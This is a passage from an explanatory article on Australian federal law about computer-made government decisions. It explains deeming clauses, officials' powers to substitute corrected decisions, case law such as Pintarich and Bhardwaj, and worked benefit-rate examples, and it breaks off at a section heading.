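# Powers to replace incorrect computer-made government decisions

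## What computer-decision clauses and substitution powers are

Australian federal agencies use computer programs to make official decisions, such as whether to pay a benefit, grant a visa or register a business name. Parliament has expressly permitted this in many Acts through a *computer-decision clause*, which lets an official arrange for a program to make decisions under the Act and treats the results as that official's own. Some Acts also contain a *substitution power*, which lets an official make a new decision in place of the program's. Parliament adds this power because programs make mistakes, and without it an official who notices a mistake may not have the legal power to correct it.

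*Use of automated decision-making by government*, a consultation paper (Attorney-General's Department, 2024), illustrates simple automation with a rule that an agency must pay any applicant who is over 18. A program works out the applicant's age from identity documents. The program might misread a birth year and refuse a 40-year-old woman. If she sends in her passport, an officer looks at it, and everyone agrees that the refusal is wrong, the question is who may change it.

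Whether an agency can lawfully correct a computer's incorrect decision depends on the relevant Act and on the kind of mistake the program made.

### Decisions, and the clauses that let computers make them

In Australian administrative law, a decision is the act that settles the matter. The courts look for an act that is "final or operative and determinative", a test that the Attorney-General's Department takes from a 1990 High Court case, *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond*. Refusing the payment meets this test, but reading the birth year off the passport is only a step towards the refusal. A step does not ordinarily count as a decision unless the Act provides for it separately and it resolves a substantive issue. So an official with power to substitute "decisions" can replace the refusal, but has no separate decision about the birth year to replace. Where a program only recommends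 a result that an officer then adopts, the decision is the officer's.

The simplest example of a computer-decision clause is section 6A of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999*, which Parliament added in 2001. In the August 2019 compilation on the Federal Register of Legislation, the section is two sentences long. The first allows the Secretary of the department to arrange for computer programs to be used, "under the Secretary's control", for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under the social security law. The second provides that a decision a program makes under such an arrangement is "taken to be a decision made by the Secretary".

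Lawyers call the second sentence a deeming rule, which treats something as true whether or not it is. If a program operating under section 6A had refused the 40-year-old, the refusal would count as the Secretary's, even though no Secretary looked at her passport.

The first sentence gives legal authority for a computer to make decisions. In the speech *iDecide*, Perry (2019), a Federal Court judge, argued that nobody can assume that a power Parliament gave to a senior official extends to a machine, or that a power to delegate to people includes a power to "delegate" to software; the authority should be "transparent and express". The second sentence attributes the computer's decision to someone, so that it has a decision-maker when a person asks for reasons or appeals. Perry was uneasy about such deeming rules. She said they require acceptance of "highly artificial constructs" of how decisions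 come about, and thought more sophisticated approaches might be necessary once people began to challenge these rules in court.

Because the law treats the program's refusal as a decision of the Secretary, the refusal has legal effect until someone with the power to change it does so. Section 6A does not cover what happens when the program is wrong.

Other clauses are longer. Section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953*, for example, covers "administrative action" as well as decisions, and deals separately with the Minister's powers and the Secretary's. Parliament wrote the clauses one Act at a time over more than two decades, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which examined a failed automated debt-recovery program, strongly criticised the result as piecemeal.

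A desktop review by the Attorney-General's Department, done for its November 2024 paper, found 46 Acts with provisions authorising automated decisions. This appears to be the latest official count, though it is now two years old. Some of the provisions only authorise automation, as section 6A does, while others add safeguards, and the department noted that recent practice favours including them. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins 2018) cites a July 2017 news article by a journalist named Elvery for an earlier list of 29 provisions across 11 federal agencies. The two figures cannot show a trend because one counts Acts and the other counts provisions. Neither figure measures how many Acts contain a substitution power, or how many agencies run a program under the authority they have.

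### Why an official may be unable to decide again

The old doctrine of *functus officio* (Latin for "having discharged the office") can prevent an officer from replacing a computer's decision. Under the doctrine, an official who has validly exercised a power may be unable to exercise it again in the same matter. The doctrine protects finality. A person who has received a licence or a grant needs to know that the agency cannot take it back because it changed its mind, and the agency needs to be able to close files. The doctrine does not depend on a human having made the first decision. Once a deeming rule makes the program's output the Secretary's decision, the power may be used up, just as it may be after a human decides.

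However, section 33(1) of the *Acts Interpretation Act 1901*, which sets general rules for reading other statutes, says that an official may exercise a power conferred by an Act "from time to time as occasion requires". Officials have often read those words as a standing permission to revisit their own decisions. The law firm Clayton Utz, in a note on the legal commentary site Mondaq, warned that this assumption "could be seriously flawed".

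Its example was a $10 million grant to the MJD Foundation from the Aboriginals Benefit Account, which the Minister for Indigenous Affairs had approved. After the change of government in 2013, a new Minister revoked the approval, relying on section 33(1). Justice Flick of the Federal Court held in 2015 that the Minister could use the power again to direct further payments out of the account, but could not use it to undo an earlier direction unless that direction had been legally void from the start. The Minister appealed. LSJ's *The latest from the Federal Court May 2017* reports that the argument before the Full Court was again about whether the particular Act was intended to prevent revocation. The first ruling is therefore better evidence of how judges approach the question than of how this case should be decided.

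The High Court of Australia later confirmed that approach in *Minister for Immigration and Border Protection v Makasa* (2021), where the Minister sought to use a visa cancellation power again after a tribunal had set aside an earlier cancellation. The Court read section 33(1) as applying "subject to a contrary intention" and found that the Minister could not use the power again. The law firm HWL Ebsworth explained that this was because the Minister was relying on substantially the same facts as before. Section 33(1) is therefore a default that each Act may displace, sometimes without express words, so an official has to read the whole Act to find out whether it applies.

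This only partly helps the woman of 40. If she applies again, there is clearly a new occasion for using the power, and the agency can pay her under the new application. But that doesn't undo the old refusal or recover any money she lost in between. *MJD Foundation* and *Makasa* are reasons to be cautious about assuming that section 33(1) also allows the officer to reopen the old refusal.

A neighbouring rule, section 33(3), is more definite but narrower. A power to issue an "instrument" of an administrative character, such as a written permission, includes a power to revoke or vary it in the same way and under the same conditions, again unless the Act shows a contrary intention. This helps an official withdraw a permit that a program should never have issued. It probably does little for someone whom the program wrongly refused, because a refusal usually leaves no permit to vary.

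The most powerful general rule comes from *Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Bhardwaj* (2002). A tribunal had upheld the cancellation of Mr Bhardwaj's student visa in his absence. He was ill, and his adviser had faxed a request to postpone the hearing, but the fax did not reach the tribunal member in time. When the tribunal discovered this, it held a hearing and decided in his favour. The Minister objected that the tribunal had no power to decide again after its first decision. A majority of the High Court disagreed. The tribunal had made a *jurisdictional error* by deciding without giving Mr Bhardwaj the hearing to which the Act entitled him. A jurisdictional error is one so serious that the decision-maker has exceeded the power Parliament gave or has failed to exercise it. The tribunal could treat such a decision as no decision, so it still had to decide his case.

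*Bhardwaj* therefore cures some computer errors and leaves others alone, and the line does not fall where an ordinary person would put it. Compare two faults in the age program with a third that could arise under a different Act, one that leaves the official a choice:

| What went wrong | Likely legal character | Can the official start again without a substitution power? |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer coded the minimum age as 21 instead of 18 | The program applied the wrong legal test, a familiar kind of jurisdictional error | Probably yes, by treating the refusal as no decision |
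| The program had the right rule but misread one birth year | Often an ordinary mistake of fact, which leaves the decision valid | In doubt; it depends on section 33(1) and the particular Act |
| The Act gave a choice, and the program reached a lawful but poor result | No legal error | In doubt, and *Bhardwaj* gives no help |

The refusal letters in the first two cases might be worded identically. To know whether the general law allows a correction, the officer has to find out where in the system the fault lay and then classify it correctly in law. The results are also perverse, because graver errors are easier to undo. An official who can see from a passport that the program got one date wrong may have less freedom to act than one who discovers that the whole program misapplied the Act.

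Relying on *Bhardwaj* is also risky, because without a court order the official is judging the validity of what the law regards as the official's own decision. If a court later finds that the first error was not jurisdictional, the first decision was valid and the second may have no legal basis. An agency might accept that risk for a single file, but automated errors tend to repeat. Perry recalled a fault in a Colorado benefits system that produced hundreds of thousands of wrongly calculated decisions. An agency facing that many errors would want a firmer legal basis than its own view of what counts as jurisdictional error.

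A well-drafted substitution power lets an official replace an incorrect computer-made decision without deciding whether that decision was void or whether section 33(1) still applies under the Act, because the power also covers decisions that are valid but wrong. Acts differ on what the official must be satisfied of before using the power.

### What happened to Mr Pintarich

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerns the opposite problem. An agency did not want to be bound by an automated letter it had sent, and it won because the court held that the letter was not a decision. No computer-decision clause helped the taxpayer.

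In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told Mr Pintarich that he owed $1.16 million. According to Huggins, about $821,000 of this was tax and about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. On 8 December an officer with authority to decide the request typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter over the Deputy Commissioner's signature block. The letter said the office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described that figure as "inclusive of" an estimated amount of interest. The officer did not check the letter before it was sent. Mr Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on the due date. In May 2016 the Deputy Commissioner decided to waive only part of the interest, which left him owing more.

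Mr Pintarich argued that the office had already made its decision in December 2014 and could not make another. Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, accepted that his reading of the letter was a natural one, but ruled against him. They held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but the officer had never reached the conclusion it expressed. The letter was therefore not a decision, and the office was free to make one in 2016.

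Justice Kerr dissented. He thought it would turn basic principles of administrative law "on its head" if an official could issue something in the form of a decision and then disown it. He also doubted that a test built on human thought could last, since complex decisions made without any human mental process were "rapidly becoming unexceptional". The majority had been reassured by its view that the facts were "quite unusual". Perry later pointed out that the court had no expert evidence on that, and that agencies use such technology precisely to send letters on a very large scale. Her point seems right. But the High Court refused Mr Pintarich permission to appeal in October 2018, which left the majority's test in place.

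A clause like section 6A solves part of this problem. It attributes a program's decision to the Secretary, so an agency could hardly argue that the decision is invalid because no human thought about it. But the clause might not have helped Mr Pintarich. Its deeming rule applies only to "a decision made by the operation of a computer program", and a court could still find that a template letter an officer had filled in without deciding anything was a misleading letter, not a decision.

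A person may be unable to hold an agency to its computer's output unless there is a deeming rule. Under such a rule, the output can bind the agency as well as the person, so the agency needs a lawful way to undo its mistakes. Substitution powers therefore exist partly because of clauses that give computers authority to decide.

### Substitution and its neighbours

Public debate often uses "override" for several kinds of correction. In an *override*, strictly speaking, an officer sees the program's result and departs from it before or when the decision is made, so there is only ever one decision. In a *substitution*, an official replaces a decision that already has legal effect. In *merits review*, either a different officer in the agency or the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART) reconsiders the facts, law and policy, usually at the request of the person affected. The ART replaced the Administrative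 Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. In *judicial review*, a court examines whether the decision was lawful, and leaves a lawful decision in place even if it was not the best one.

The statutes separate substitution from merits review less clearly than these definitions do. Section 6A, for example, has no substitution power attached, but it hardly needs one. Under section 126 of the same Act, in the Federal Register of Legislation's December 2025 compilation, the Secretary may review an officer's decision without an application if satisfied that there is "sufficient reason" to do so, and may then set it aside and substitute a new one. On an ordinary reading, this power covers computer-made decisions because the deeming rule treats them as the Secretary's. If the woman of 40 had been claiming a social security payment, the officer holding her passport could have asked someone with the Secretary's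 delegated authority to correct the refusal that day, whether the program had misread the law or her date of birth.

Some Acts with a computer-decision clause have no provision like section 126. Under those Acts, a right to merits review may still exist, but it usually depends on the affected person noticing the error and asking for review. The Attorney-General's Department describes a power to substitute as a "separate avenue" for correcting errors, additional to merits review. An official can use the power without waiting for a complaint, which matters most to people who do not know that a program decided their case or that the decision was wrong.

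## Finding the power and deciding whether the computer was wrong

An officer who suspects that a program has made a mistake has to find out whether the Act contains a substitution power, and then whether the case meets the conditions for using it. The conditions vary widely between Acts, and several health Acts require only that an official be satisfied that the program's decision is incorrect. Under the *Migration Act 1958*, the program must have malfunctioned and the new decision must be better for the applicant, so an officer could be certain that a visa decision was wrong and still be unable to use the power.

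### Finding the clause

Federal Acts commonly use the phrase "computer program", so searching for it is a sensible start, but this misses some clauses. The Attorney-General's Department points to others that refer to "electronic means", to "methods (including technologies)" or, in the *Business Names Registration Act 2011*, to "processes to assist decision making". A substitution power usually sits in a later subsection of the computer-decision clause, but the Migration Act puts it in a separate section, 495B, after the computer-decision clause in section 495A.

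The officer also needs the right version of the Act. The Federal Register of Legislation publishes compilations, each showing the law in force on a single date. For example, the 16 December 2025 compilation of the *Australian Citizenship Act 2007*, which has a computer-decision clause at section 48, leaves out amendments that had not yet started and underlines their details in the endnotes. The date could also matter in veterans' law. Parliament added a substitution power to it in 2017, and a 2025 Act amended the same legislation again, so anyone relying on the 2017 wording should check the current compilation first.

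The officer has to read the arrangement as well as the Act. An *arrangement* is the formal step by which an official puts a program into use, and these powers apply to decisions the program made under it. In July 2018 a senior official in the health department signed one for the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. The TGA's *Arrangement under section 7C of the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989* (2018) names the program, TGA Business Services, and specifies the decisions it may make, including some cancellations of a product's registration or listing. If the program made a decision outside that list, the officer could not use section 7C to replace it. More basically, the program would have had no authority under the arrangement to make the decision.

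An officer doesn't always need to replace a conflicting computer-made decision. Under the biosecurity and imported food clauses added by the *Agriculture Legislation Amendment (Streamlining Administration) Act 2021* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021), a computer-made decision has no effect to the extent that it conflicts with an earlier decision by an officer about the same goods. If an inspector has ordered a container held and the program later releases it, the hold stands, although someone should still correct the system before the container leaves the dock.

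### Who may substitute, and what they may replace

The table compares eight provisions. The last column gives the date of each provision's wording, because the entries for veterans, biosecurity and imported food show the clauses as Parliament first passed them.

| Provision | Who may substitute | What they may replace | Trigger | Could the new result be worse for the person? | Date of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
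| *National Health Act 1953*, s 101B | The Minister, the Secretary or the Chief Executive Medicare, depending on who arranged for the program | Decisions | Satisfied that the decision is incorrect | Yes | April 2024 |
| *Health Insurance Act 1973*, s 3GC | The Chief Executive Medicare | Actions | Satisfied that the action is incorrect | Yes | November 2025 |
| *Military Rehabilitation and Compensation Act 2004*, computer-decision clause | The Commission that administers the Act | Decisions and determinations | Satisfied that the decision or determination is incorrect | Yes | 2017, as passed |
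| *Therapeutic Goods Act 1989*, s 7C | The Secretary | Decisions | Satisfied that the decision is incorrect, with a 60-day limit | Yes | September 2025 |
| *Biosecurity Act 2015*, s 541A | A biosecurity officer | Decisions | Satisfied that the decision is inconsistent with the Act's objects, or that another is more appropriate | Yes | 2021, as passed |
| *Imported Food Control Act 1992*, s 20A | An authorised officer | Decisions | The same as in the Biosecurity Act | Yes | 2021, as passed |
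| *Migration Act 1958*, s 495B | The Minister | Decisions | A certificate states that the program was not functioning correctly, and the new decision is more favourable to the applicant | No | June 2026 |
| *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999*, s 6A | Nobody, under this section | Nothing | None | Not applicable | August 2019 |

The social security entry is less bleak than it looks, because the Secretary's separate power of review in section 126 does the same work.

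The person who controls a program does not always have the power to replace its decisions. Section 101B of the National Health Act, as published on the free online legal library AustLII, gives that power to the "responsible person", meaning whoever made the arrangement to use the program. If the Minister made it, the program still runs under the Secretary's control, but the Minister holds the power to replace its decisions. A departmental officer therefore has to look at the arrangement, not just the Act, to know whose authority to ask for. The veterans' clause divides the roles differently. Computerworld reported that the proposed law would let the department's secretary arrange for the programs, while the text on the Federal Register of Legislation gives the power of substitution to the Commission.

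The minister or secretary named in the clause will seldom read the file personally. In the Federal Register of Legislation's June 2026 compilation of the Migration Act, the Minister may delegate any power under the Act in signed writing. A separate power in the Act, to replace certain tribunal decisions about protection visas, "may only be exercised by the Minister personally". Section 495B has no such restriction, which is good evidence that a delegate can use its power. Similarly, under the Therapeutic Goods Act, the official who signed the 2018 arrangement did so as the Secretary's delegate for the purposes of section 7C.

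The agriculture clauses give the power to replace decisions directly to front-line officers. The contrast with the power to arrange for the program is sharpest in the Imported Food Control Act. Under section 20A, the Secretary may delegate the power to arrange for the program only to members of the Senior Executive Service, the top ranks of the public service, while authorised officers can replace the program's decisions in their own right. Giving officers this power suits work at a port, where they may be looking at the goods, but it also leaves room for them to differ from one another. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Administrative Review Council, a federal advisory body, recommended that a decision-maker talk to a senior officer before overriding an expert system. Neither agriculture clause requires this.

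The officer then has to check what the power allows someone to replace. Section 101B lets a program take any "administrative action", which includes making decisions, exercising powers, complying with obligations and doing anything related to these, but its substitution power covers only decisions. If a program sends a notice with the wrong date, section 101B therefore provides no authority to substitute a new one, and the officer has to ask whether the agency can send another under its ordinary powers. Often it can, since a notice does not usually settle anything. The lack of a substitution power is a problem, however, when an action that is not a decision seriously affects a person.

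Under section 3GC of the Health Insurance Act, in AustLII's copy, the computer program takes "actions" required by two particular sections of the Act, and the Chief Executive Medicare may substitute another action for an incorrect one. Because the power covers "actions", there is no need to argue about whether the program's output was final enough to count as a decision. However, the power is narrow because it applies only to those two sections.

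Officials can use most of these powers to make a person worse off. Only section 495B expressly requires the new decision to be better for the person. Under the other powers, if a program had approved a payment to a 16-year-old when the minimum age was 18, an official could replace the approval with a refusal. A court might read some limit into a particular Act, but the substitution provisions don't suggest one. The official would still have to deal with fairness to the applicant and with any money already paid.

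### What "incorrect" covers

The most common trigger in the table depends on the words "satisfied" and "incorrect". "Satisfied" means that the official must personally reach the required conclusion before using the power. The official does not need to be certain, but courts generally expect the conclusion to be reasonable, based on some evidence and consistent with a proper understanding of the Act. Aphone call from a claimant who thinks a payment looks low is a reason to investigate, but usually not enough to use the power. A passport showing a different birth year from the one the program used would normally be enough.

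None of the provisions in the table defines "incorrect", but the word describes the decision rather than the program. An official can therefore meet the condition without finding a bug or knowing how the software works. The decision is incorrect if applying the Act to the right facts leads to a different result. An official can check this in practice by making the decision again from the original documents rather than from the figures in the computer, because any error in those figures would carry over into the new decision.

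A faulty program can also reach the right result. Suppose a program applies a minimum age of 21 instead of 18 and refuses a boy of 15. The Act requires that refusal, so it seems strained to call it incorrect because the program applied the wrong age. A court might still hold that the decision was invalid because it was made under the wrong legal test, but a substituted decision would also be a refusal.

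It is harder to say which facts count. A decision may be right on the information the program had but wrong on the actual facts. If a claimant mistyped her birth year, an agency might argue that it made no error and that she should apply again. The better reading is probably that the decision is still incorrect, since the clause does not make the power depend on who was at fault. A later change in her circumstances, such as a fall in income in June, does not make a payment rate set in May incorrect, although she may be entitled to a new decision from June.

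The most important uncertainty is whether a power to replace an "incorrect" decision covers cases with more than one lawful answer. Tribunals reviewing a decision on its merits look for the "correct or preferable" one. In the usual explanation, "correct" applies where the law allows only one answer and "preferable" where the decision-maker has to choose. A substitution power that refers only to an "incorrect" decision appears to leave out the cases that involve a choice. The Attorney-General's Department uses "incorrect" in this narrower sense, describing the replacement decision as "the only possible decision available on the facts and the law".

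"Incorrect" arguably has a wider meaning. Parliament attached some of these powers to programs that could make evaluative decisions, and on a narrow reading the power would rarely apply to those decisions, where a program's judgement is least reliable. For example, section 7C of the Therapeutic Goods Act (Federal Register of Legislation compilation, September 2025) allows a program to be used for any decision the Secretary may make under the Act. Some of those decisions require considerable judgement, such as whether a proposed change to a product's entry indicates any reduction in quality, safety or efficacy. However, the agriculture clauses support the narrow reading, because their trigger includes the words "more appropriate in the circumstances", which would have been unnecessary if "incorrect" already covered decisions that were merely worse than an alternative.

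The comparison between Acts is not conclusive, because Parliament wrote them at different times for different agencies. Still, an official who may replace a computer's decision only if it is "incorrect" would have a weak legal basis for replacing a lawful decision just because another seemed preferable. It is safer to identify and record a specific error of fact or law.

The same Therapeutic Goods Act shows that the scope of a correction power depends on what "incorrect" describes. Under section 9D, the Secretary may vary an entry in the register of therapeutic goods if it contains "information that is incomplete or incorrect", whether a person or a computer put it there. If the only problem is a wrong detail in the register, an officer may not need to replace the underlying decision.

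### When the trigger is a malfunction or a better result

Section 495B of the Migration Act requires much more. A certificate under another part of the Act must relate to both the program and the particular decision, and must state that the program "was not functioning correctly". The new decision must be one that was possible under the same provision as the original, and must be more favourable to the applicant.

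An official's conviction that the decision was wrong does not meet these conditions. Section 7C of the Therapeutic Goods Act requires the Secretary to be "satisfied" that its condition is met. Section 495B does not use that word, so a court could decide for itself whether the certificate existed and whether the new decision was more favourable. If a power applies when a decision is "incorrect", the official can redo the decision and compare the results, but if it applies when the program malfunctioned, the official needs to know why the result was wrong, which may require system logs and help from the people who maintain the program.

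Section 495B covers only a small group of cases, but where its conditions are met, it applies despite any contrary federal law or common law rule. An agency would therefore not need to argue about functus officio, the doctrine that may prevent an official from deciding the same matter twice.

Section 495B lets the Minister replace a computer's decision only with a more favourable one, which protects people who have relied on the original. Someone who receives a visa may resign from a job and fly to Australia, and the Minister can't use section 495B to take the visa back on the ground that the program should have refused it. The Minister may have other powers to cancel it, with their own conditions. Deciding which decision is more favourable is simple for a cash payment, because more money is better. It could be difficult for a visa that allowed a longer stay but fewer hours of work, and section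 495B gives no method for weighing one against the other.

Under the agriculture trigger, by contrast, a biosecurity officer may replace a computer-made decision if it is inconsistent with the *objects* of the Act, meaning the purposes Parliament set out for it, or if another decision would be more appropriate. The officer does not have to find an error. For example, if a program lawfully clears a shipment under its rules, an officer who notices signs of a pest could still substitute a decision to hold it. This leaves importers with less certainty, since an officer who reasonably takes a different view can replace a lawful clearance.

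### Four ways a program can go wrong

Four faults show how the triggers differ: wrong input, wrong code, a wrong reading of the law, and a rule that the program applied correctly but that suits the case badly. The age rule from the previous section, under which an agency must pay any applicant over 18, illustrates most of the differences.

| Fault | "Incorrect" | "More appropriate" | Malfunction and more favourable |
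|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | Met | Met | Usually not met |
| Wrong code | Met | Met | Met, if there is a certificate and the new decision helps the person |
| Wrong reading of the law | Met | Met | Doubtful |
| Faithful result of a badly fitting rule | Not met if the Act fixes the rule; arguable if the agency chose it | Met only if the Act allows another result | Not met |

Wrong input is probably the easiest fault to explain to the person affected. If an officer enters a 40-year-old woman's birth year as 2014 instead of 1984, and the program refuses her because of it, the refusal is incorrect even though the program correctly processed the date it received. Real cases can be less obvious. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes an incomplete record entry that led to the unlawful automatic cancellation of a man's bridging visa. A power triggered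 by a malfunction usually doesn't cover wrong input. It might apply if the program itself misread the date from a scanned passport, because reading the passport would then be part of what the program was supposed to do.

A malfunction trigger fits coding faults better than other kinds of error. For example, a programmer might type 81 when the agency meant to set the minimum age at 18. The program would then depart from its specification and refuse nearly everybody. All three triggers could apply, because everyone 18 or over whom the program refused would be better off with a correct decision. If the programmer typed 8 instead, the program would pay children, and the agency could not use section 495B to correct those decisions because the replacements would be less favourable.

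On the screen, a wrong reading of the law looks similar to a typing slip in the code. Suppose the agency's policy staff read "over 18" as meaning 19 or older and wrote that into the specification, which the programmer coded perfectly. If the Act in fact covers people from the day after their eighteenth birthday, the program's refusal of someone aged 18 and a half is incorrect. The program was "functioning correctly" if the standard is its specification, but not if the standard is the Act. Using the specification as the standard seems closer to the ordinary meaning of a program functioning, but it has the unattractive result that a refusal caused by a typing slip could be corrected under the power, while one caused by a mistaken legal instruction could not.

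Correcting this fault also requires the official to decide what the Act means. Evidence may be enough to show that the computer misread a passport, but when the meaning of a phrase is disputed, the official's satisfaction that the computer was wrong depends on a sound legal interpretation. One official's view could affect thousands of decisions. The Attorney-General's Department lists algorithms that "misrepresent, oversimplify, or misunderstand the law" among the coding errors that can lead to legal error. An official who finds such an error will probably need legal advice before replacing any decisions.

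The last fault divides into two cases, depending on where the unsuitable rule comes from. If the Act excludes everyone under 18, a program that refuses a girl of 17 years and 11 months has made the only lawful decision, however hard her circumstances, so the decision is not incorrect. The wider agriculture trigger would not help even if it applied, because a power to choose a more appropriate decision does not allow a decision that the Act rules out, so the remedy is to amend the Act.

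The position is different if the Act leaves a choice and the agency has reduced that choice to a rule. Imagine an Act that lets an agency accept a late claim where this is "reasonable", and a program that accepts claims up to 14 days late and refuses the rest. A man lodges his claim on day 15 because he was in hospital. If the trigger is that another decision would be "more appropriate", an officer could accept the claim. If the trigger is that the decision was "incorrect", one view is that the officer can't, because another official might reasonably have refused the claim, so there was no single right answer. The opposing view, which seems stronger, is that the Act required someone to consider whether the delay was reasonable, and nobody did. The officer would need to rely on that legal failure, because preferring a more generous result would not be enough. The Attorney-General's Department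 recognises the risk that automation may apply fixed criteria inflexibly where the decision should depend on the individual case.

A program's decision is not wrong merely because nobody thought about it. Both agriculture clauses provide that a program may make a decision "without any state of mind being formed". They also require the official in charge of the program to take reasonable steps to ensure that its decisions rest on grounds an officer could have used. An importer could argue that a decision was wrong because it rested on a ground that no officer was entitled to use.

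### The Department's three bases for substitution

In its 2024 consultation paper, the Attorney-General's Department set out three possible bases for a general substitution power and suggested which decisions each might suit. These were options for a future law, but they also help in reading existing laws.

An official could replace an *incorrect* decision with the correct one. The Department thought this would suit a law limited to decisions with objective criteria and no discretion, such as a payment that follows from a person's age. The power would be fairly predictable, because two officials with the same facts should reach the same answer.

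An official could replace an *undesirable* decision with the correct or preferable one. This would suit decisions that involve discretion or evaluation, where the facts and the law allow several results, such as the late claim from hospital. The agriculture clauses are close to this model, though they use the words "more appropriate". Such a power corrects poor judgement as well as error, but it makes every discretionary decision by a program less final. The Department noted that finality has to be weighed against the need to avoid unfair advantage or disadvantage from automation.

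An official could also have power to substitute a decision only for certain outcomes, such as when the new decision would be more favourable to the person. The Department thought this might suit decisions where substitution could seriously and unfairly disadvantage people, and where computer errors were unlikely to result in inappropriate windfalls. It would not suit a program that sometimes pays people thousands of dollars too much, because the agency could use the power to correct underpayments but not overpayments.

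The last basis, "more favourable", limits what the official may put in place of the original decision, whereas "incorrect" and "undesirable" describe what is wrong with that decision. A law could combine the two kinds, for instance by allowing an official to replace an incorrect decision only with a more favourable one. Section 495B is already a combination, and it requires a malfunction, which is not one of the Department's three bases.

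Existing clauses do not always match bases to decisions as the Department does. Section 7C of the Therapeutic Goods Act allows a computer-made decision to be replaced if it is "incorrect", but permits automation of any decision by the Secretary, including those that require judgement. An agency can reduce the mismatch by limiting what it automates, as the 2018 arrangement did by listing specified decisions. The Act would still let the agency give the program more evaluative work later, but the power to replace "incorrect" decisions may not be enough to correct the results.

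### A benefit paid at the wrong rate

To see how these distinctions affect one person, suppose an Act provides a benefit of $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $200. The Act allows no discretion. A man with a part-time job earns $1,000 a month and sends in a payslip showing this. An officer enters the $1,000 in the box for fortnightly income, and the program sets the man's benefit from that figure.

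The program takes $200 from $1,000, leaving $800, and halves it to get a reduction of $400. It therefore pays him $200 a fortnight.

His real fortnightly income is $1,000 × 12 ÷ 26, or $461.54, which is $261.54 above the threshold. Half of that excess, $130.77, is subtracted from $600, so his correct benefit is $469.23. He is losing $269.23 each fortnight, or $7,000 a year.

The decision that set his rate at $200 is the one to replace. The income figure was only a step towards it, so the officer should correct the figure and then make a new decision about the rate. If the program makes a separate decision every fortnight, every decision based on the wrong income is incorrect, and the officer has to identify them all.

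The error meets an "incorrect" trigger because the payslip shows the right income and the formula produces only one answer. The officer needs to use the conversion that the Act requires. The calculation above treats a year as 26 fortnights, while a conversion based on 365 days would give $469.86. The $200 rate is wrong either way, but the 63-cent difference affects the new rate.

A "more appropriate" trigger like the one in the Biosecurity Act would also be met, since the only lawful rate must be more appropriate than an unlawful one. The Department's "undesirable" basis fits less naturally, because it is meant for decisions with several possible answers. A trigger requiring only a more favourable result would be met too, as $469.23 is better for him than $200.

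A trigger like section 495B would not be met. The new decision would be more favourable, but the program functioned correctly on the number it received, and nobody could properly certify otherwise. The man's payslip, his loss and the obvious mistake in his file would all be the same, but the officer would have to look for another power to correct the mistake.

The answer changes if the fault is in the software. Suppose the form had asked for monthly income, and the program had treated the $1,000 as fortnightly because a programmer left out the conversion. An official could then obtain a certificate of malfunction and pay him the correct rate, even though his original payments would have been the same in both cases.

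The reverse error produces an overpayment. A woman earns $1,000 a fortnight, but an officer enters it as monthly income. The program converts it to $461.54 a fortnight and pays her $469.23 when the Act allows only $200. Her rate is incorrect by the same amount as his was, so an "incorrect" trigger lets the official reduce it. A power limited to more favourable decisions would leave the overpayment in place, whether the officer or the program made the mistake.

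## Whether the official must correct the error

Suppose the man on $200 a fortnight rings the agency. An official with power to replace computer-made decisions reads the man's payslip, sees that someone entered his monthly income as fortnightly, and agrees that the Act entitles him to $469.23. A clause that applies when a decision is "incorrect" allows the official to correct the rate, but it is much less clear that the clause requires the official to do so.

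A law could require an official to look for errors, to consider using the power after learning of a possible error, or to substitute a new decision once satisfied that the old one is wrong. According to the Attorney-General's Department, most existing frameworks do not oblige officials to substitute a decision. None of the powers compared in the previous section requires a search for errors, and only section 495B of the Migration Act deals expressly with whether anyone has to consider substitution.

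No court appears to have interpreted any of these powers in a published judgment, so the answer depends on analogy with other powers, such as those to license a pathology centre, amend a tax bill or investigate a clergyman. The better argument is probably that an official should consider a credible report of an error, and needs a good reason to leave someone without money that the Act plainly gives them. However, in the closest High Court case, a person who had been overcharged lost.

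### What "may" means

Substitution powers provide that an official "may" substitute a decision. Under section 33(2A) of the *Acts Interpretation Act 1901*, where an Act provides that a person "may" do something, it is done "at the discretion of the person, court or body". The rule does not apply if the Act shows a contrary intention. It also covers only Acts passed after the rule began, but this should rarely matter because the rule was in force by 2000 and the computer-decision clauses discussed here date from 2001 onwards, even where Parliament inserted them into much older Acts.

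Justice Finn of the Federal Court quoted the rule in *Gribbles Pathology (Victoria) Pty Ltd v The Minister for Health* (2000), a case that shows how a court decides whether "may" means "must". Gribbles wanted to move one of its specimen collection centres to new premises in Rowville, Victoria. Under the *Health Insurance Act 1973*, the Minister could approve a licence "only if" the centre met five conditions, on matters such as equipment and staff. The Act also prohibits certain arrangements between pathology companies and the doctors who send them work. A delegate of the Minister thought the rent of about $5,062 a square metre each year looked too high, and asked who was behind the landlord. Gribbles argued that the rent was not one of the five conditions, and that the Minister had to approve the licence once those conditions were met.

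Justice Finn disagreed. He presumed that "may" had its ordinary, permissive meaning unless something in the Act displaced it. The relevant Part of the Act used "may", "must" and "shall" in ways that suggested the drafter had chosen between them. Parliament had also been worried about inducements to doctors, so it was unlikely to have stopped the Minister from asking about the landlord. He treated the five conditions as a minimum. He added that the discretion had limits, and that a company in Gribbles' position could reasonably expect that it would ordinarily get a licence if it met the conditions.

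The same check works for substitution powers. Section 495A of the Migration Act, for example, lets the Minister use a program for purposes for which the Minister "may, or must" make a decision. A drafter who had just distinguished the two words probably did not use "may" to mean "must" in the next section. However, most substitution powers give someone arguing that the official must act slightly more support than Gribbles had. They let the official act "if" a condition is met, without the word "only", which had helped the Minister in that case to present the five conditions as a minimum.

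### When "may" becomes "must"

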